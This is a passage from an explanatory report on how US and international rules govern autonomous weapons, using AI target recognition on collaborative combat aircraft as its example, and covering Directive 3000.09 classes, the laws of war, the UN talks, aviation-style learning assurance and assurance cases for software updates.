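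- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select objects, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by selecting only objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it is expected to last. The Institute for Law & AI lists a waiver policy of this kind among the notable parts of the defence act for 2026.

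Very little is known about how the review works in practice. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had needed a review as of 2019. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon for months whether any autonomous weapon had since been reviewed, but the Pentagon declined to answer. If none has, the reason could be that the Pentagon builds few autonomous weapons, or that programmes design their weapons to fit the exemptions.

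The January 2023 edition still appears to be in force in December 2026. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update seems to have been published. The memorandum tells the military both to remove unnecessary barriers to fielding AI and to maintain rigorous testing, so it gives little indication of which aim the update will favour.

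### How a CCA is classed

The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target, so the Air Force's promise that a human will release every weapon does not by itself determine how the directive classes a collaborative combat aircraft.

| What the jet does | Class under the 2023 directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks one track that the pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Finds and labels ten vehicles, and attacks the ones the pilot approves | Semi-autonomous | No |
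| Attacks a tank it has found unless the pilot objects within 30 seconds | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Attacks any aircraft that enters a block of sky in the next ten minutes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots down a missile aimed at itself, while the pilot can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, as defence of an uncrewed vehicle |

The July 2026 missile shot, in which an operator ordered an attack on one track, belongs in the top row. The missile also belongs there because it pursues a target that a person chose, even though its own radar guides it at the end of its flight.

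The exemption requires that a weapon have no autonomous mode, so a jet with such a mode needs the review even if the Air Force promises never to switch it on. A software update could quickly add such a mode, so a jet's classification depends on its software version rather than its aircraft type.

"Specific groups of targets" is the hardest phrase to apply. Three tanks the pilot can see on the screen are clearly a specific group. "All the tanks in the valley" might be one too, but then the classifier decides which objects belong to it, and the pilot has approved a description without judging any object. A July 2026 essay in Just Security warned that people routinely confuse the directive's classes, and questioned whether the classes are precise enough for some kinds of target groups. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that AI targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right.

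That proposal has considerable merit, because recognition errors do their harm mainly in the systems in the second row of the table. If the software labels 49 harmless vehicles as tanks and a hurried pilot approves most of them, the jet still counts as semi-autonomous and no senior official has to review it. The directive treats human selection as a real check but does not require anyone to measure how many wrong labels the human rejects.

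### What the law of armed conflict adds

Every new US weapon also needs a legal review. Most countries have this duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol but requires similar reviews under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results.

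A reviewer first asks whether the weapon is unlawful by nature, for instance because nobody can aim it at a particular military target. A jet with a mediocre classifier would probably pass, since it can be used lawfully somewhere. Deciding under which conditions its use is lawful is harder, because the example software's "tank" labels are mostly right where tanks are common but mostly wrong where they are rare. A useful review would therefore limit approval to stated conditions, such as open desert with no civilian traffic, and leave the commander to establish that they apply.

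Three rules then govern each attack, and recognition errors affect them differently.

The rule of distinction forbids directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects. A mistaken strike does not automatically break this rule, because the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. But the protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and it applies a similar presumption to objects such as houses and schools. A commander who knows that most of the labels in this valley are wrong can therefore hardly claim to have had no doubt.

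Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The estimate usually starts from what the target is supposed to be. If there is a 13% chance that a "tank" in an empty field is a tractor, there is also a 13% chance that a farmer is sitting in it. An estimate that treats the label as fact would count no civilians at risk.

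The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the equipment and time available, so better equipment can make the duty stricter. If the jet carries an infrared camera and nothing forces a quick decision, attacking on the radar label alone is hard to justify.

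None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy. Supporters of the present law see this as a strength, since it lets the standard vary with the danger. It also means that engineers cannot use a test result, however good, to show that a system "complies with the law of armed conflict". Tests can measure how often a system labels objects correctly in known conditions, but a person has to apply the law to those results.

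### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference. Travers (2026) wrote beforehand in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that they would discuss the basis for a future agreement there.

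Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the conference adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

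Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny blame Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both the United States and Russia. Both governments had opposed binding rules before the conference, so Russia may have been the one still objecting at the end.

More than 100 states wanted a new law, arguing that autonomous weapons raise problems the drafters of existing law did not foresee. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate it within a year. A common argument is that responsibility is hard to assign when a machine chooses the wrong target, because the programmer, the commander and the manufacturer can each blame the others, and the machine cannot be punished.

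Opponents of a treaty argue mainly that the law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon. The United States has also long argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate, and the White House memorandum says AI can enable operations that minimise harm to civilians. The memorandum accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, which suggests a further worry that a treaty would constrain only the countries that obeyed it.

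States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the objectors, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The largest military powers stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

Even a strong treaty might change little for the jet in the valley, because most proposals would ban or restrict weapons that attack without meaningful human control, and a pilot who approves each target appears to provide that control. To reduce recognition errors, the treaty would have to specify what the person approving a target must be able to know and how much time they get to check it.

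### Borrowing from civil aviation

Civil regulators have gone further in working out what evidence a learned system needs. Under DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aviation software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code to a test. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every decision in the code. This is far too easy for a neural network to pass, because its code consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and processing a single picture of a tank runs nearly all of it. The network's behavior depends on millions of parameters that engineers didn't write and that aren't mentioned in the requirements.

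The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to data and training. Engineers define the operating conditions, show that their data cover those conditions, and keep training and test data apart. They estimate how far performance could drop on new data from the same conditions. They check the trained network again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because compression and rounding can change its outputs.

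| Guidance | Status | What it adds to conventional software certification |
|---|---|---|
| EASA learning assurance | Guidance since 2021, expanded in 2024; consultation on formal rules opened in November 2025 | Evidence on data coverage, training and performance on new data |
| ARP6983/ED-324, from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE | Still a draft in late 2025 | A shared development process for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, starting with models that stop learning before use |
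| JSP 936, UK Ministry of Defence | In force; version 1.1 dates from November 2024 | A named senior officer responsible for AI, ethical risk assessment, and evidence throughout the system's life |
| European Defence Agency white paper on trustworthy AI | Published in May 2025; not binding | Recommendations on shared terms, standards, testing and human factors in defence |

EASA has no authority over military aircraft, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a European air force can use the civil methods but does not have to.

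They would transfer well to some parts of the jet, such as a network that estimates the distance to another aircraft, because engineers can list its operating conditions and collect data for them. The method fails for target recognition because it requires engineers to show that the data cover the conditions, and an opponent can change those conditions and keep new vehicles out of sight.

Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adaptive opponents, but it gives engineers no method for deciding when they have tested enough. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, treat the transfer of civil methods to hostile conditions as unfinished work. Their institute, fortiss in Munich, offers itself as a partner for that work, so it has an interest in describing it as unfinished. Their timetable still seems realistic, with demonstrations of step-by-step certification between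 2027 and 2029 and validation under realistic conditions by 2030, around when the first large CCA fleet is due.

### An assurance case for the valley

An assurance case sets out the reasons for believing a claim about a system so that others can challenge them. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives an argument and evidence for each. The main claim here might be, "In this valley, this week, the pilot and the jet will fly safely and attack only enemy tanks that they may lawfully attack."

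| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jet keeps clear of the ground and other aircraft | A monitor overrides unsafe commands in time | Proof about the flight model, flight tests, measured sensor errors | Good within the tested limits |
| No weapon leaves without a current human order | Simple software blocks release if the order is missing or has expired | Proof about the release software, lost-link tests | Good |
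| A "tank" label confirmed by two sensors is usually right | The sensors did well in tests, and the valley resembles the tests | Labelled images, estimates of traffic in the valley | Weak |
| The pilot rejects most wrong labels | The pilot has time and other evidence | Exercises with planted errors | Moderate at best |
| The attack is lawful | The commander and a legal adviser have judged the facts | Intelligence, rules of engagement, estimate of civilian harm | Depends on the label and the time available |

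The label is the weakest box because there is almost no evidence that the valley resembles the tests. The test images may be excellent evidence, but only of how the system performs in the tests. The boxes below also depend on the label, since the pilot and the lawyer both start with an object already labelled a tank.

A calculation for the same valley, sensors and pilot as before shows how much depends on that one assumption. The pilot now reviews only the labels that both sensors confirm, and the table gives the share of approved attacks that would hit something other than a tank:

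| How the sensors' errors are related | Pilot rejects 90% of wrong labels | Pilot rejects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 9.4% | 34% |

The wrongful share varies about twentyfold, depending on two numbers that nobody can measure in the valley before the attack. A release lock that failed once in 1,000 orders would hardly change the result, so more work on the lock would lengthen the case without making the attack safer. The calculation is also optimistic about the pilot, because it assumes the pilot's mistakes are independent of the sensors' mistakes.

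An assurance case is useful because a reviewer can find its weak part and refuse to sign. Counting the good parts can mislead readers, since four good ones do not make up for a bad one. In the valley example, an honest reviewer could approve the flight and the search, but allow attacks only with evidence from outside the jet, such as a report from soldiers who can see the tank.

### Keeping the case current

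The case describes only one version of the software. Armed forces buy hardware to last decades, but software needs changes within weeks and AI models sometimes within hours, a mismatch that Sofia and colleagues call the "lifecycle paradox". They say an update can change, among other things, the logic that enforces rules of engagement. A mistaken update could therefore weaken a legal limit without any physical change to the aircraft.

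Continuous assurance aims to update the assurance argument along with the software. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three phases. Before use, engineers link each claim to the proof or test that supports it. During use, monitors check the assumptions behind the claims, and a claim is reopened if its confidence score falls below a limit such as 0.95. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which to prove, simulate or review again, based on cost and danger.

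Suppose a monthly update retrains the jet's classifier to recognise a new vehicle. The claims about collisions and the release lock stay valid if the new software cannot affect collision avoidance or the lock. The claim about the classifier's labels becomes invalid, because any label may have changed. The claim about the pilot becomes uncertain, because the pilot learned to spot the old version's mistakes. Engineers can spend the month reassessing those last two claims instead of all of them.

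Abeywickrama and colleagues built only part of the first phase. Their program rewrites the argument automatically when the results of one proof tool change, but engineers still have to link the results of the other tool by hand. Their example was a robot that visits four fixed points in a nuclear store, slows down above one radiation level and stops above a higher one. A sensor can measure radiation, but the only check on the jet's label is the classifier's own score, which can stay high when the label is wrong. A monitor that reopens claims needs reports of errors, and often nobody goes back to the valley to check what was there.

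The directive requires a new senior review if a change to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures makes it substantially different. One retrained classifier may not meet that threshold, but twelve small updates in a year could together produce a substantially different weapon. A sensible rule would compare each version with the last one the officials approved rather than with the previous version. The White House memorandum adds a useful safeguard by requiring that the government know about and approve any material change a company makes to an AI system the forces depend on.

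### How much testing before fielding

Those who want faster fielding can point to real harm from delay. A jet that arrives five years late protects nobody during those years, and software in Ukraine has improved through months of use that no test range could imitate. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has also criticised how the Pentagon tests weapons and described the test organisations' role as reactive. Programme officials have told the GAO that problems discovered in testing contribute to delays.

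But the GAO recommends involving testers earlier rather than testing less. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO director Shelby Oakley presents the practices of leading companies as a roadmap for the Pentagon. When testers discover a fault late, the delay comes from the fault itself, which would have reached the squadron without the test.

Critics fear that the Pentagon will take shortcuts. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees operational tests to 46 people, about half its former size. A week after the 2026 memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid rewrite of the directive and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment.

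The Pentagon's oversight of AI was already thin. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO audit whose sample included target recognition and counter-camouflage projects. Officials told the auditors that projects did not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) adds, from the same audit, that the AI oversight office was 70% understaffed and that nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished. These gaps do not show that any particular weapon is unsafe, but they make it less likely that someone will notice an unsafe one.

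The case for early use is strongest where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. If a new version of the mission software flies a poor search pattern, the pilot sees it the same day, the monitor prevents a collision, and the company can correct it within a week. Early use does replace some testing in such cases. Recognition errors in attacks can be harder to detect. If a missile destroys a tractor labelled "tank", the jet records a success, so more flying does not necessarily reveal the error, and the people who could report it may be dead. It is worth waiting for independent tests of recognition against vehicles whose identity someone has established, even if the rest of the jet is already in service.
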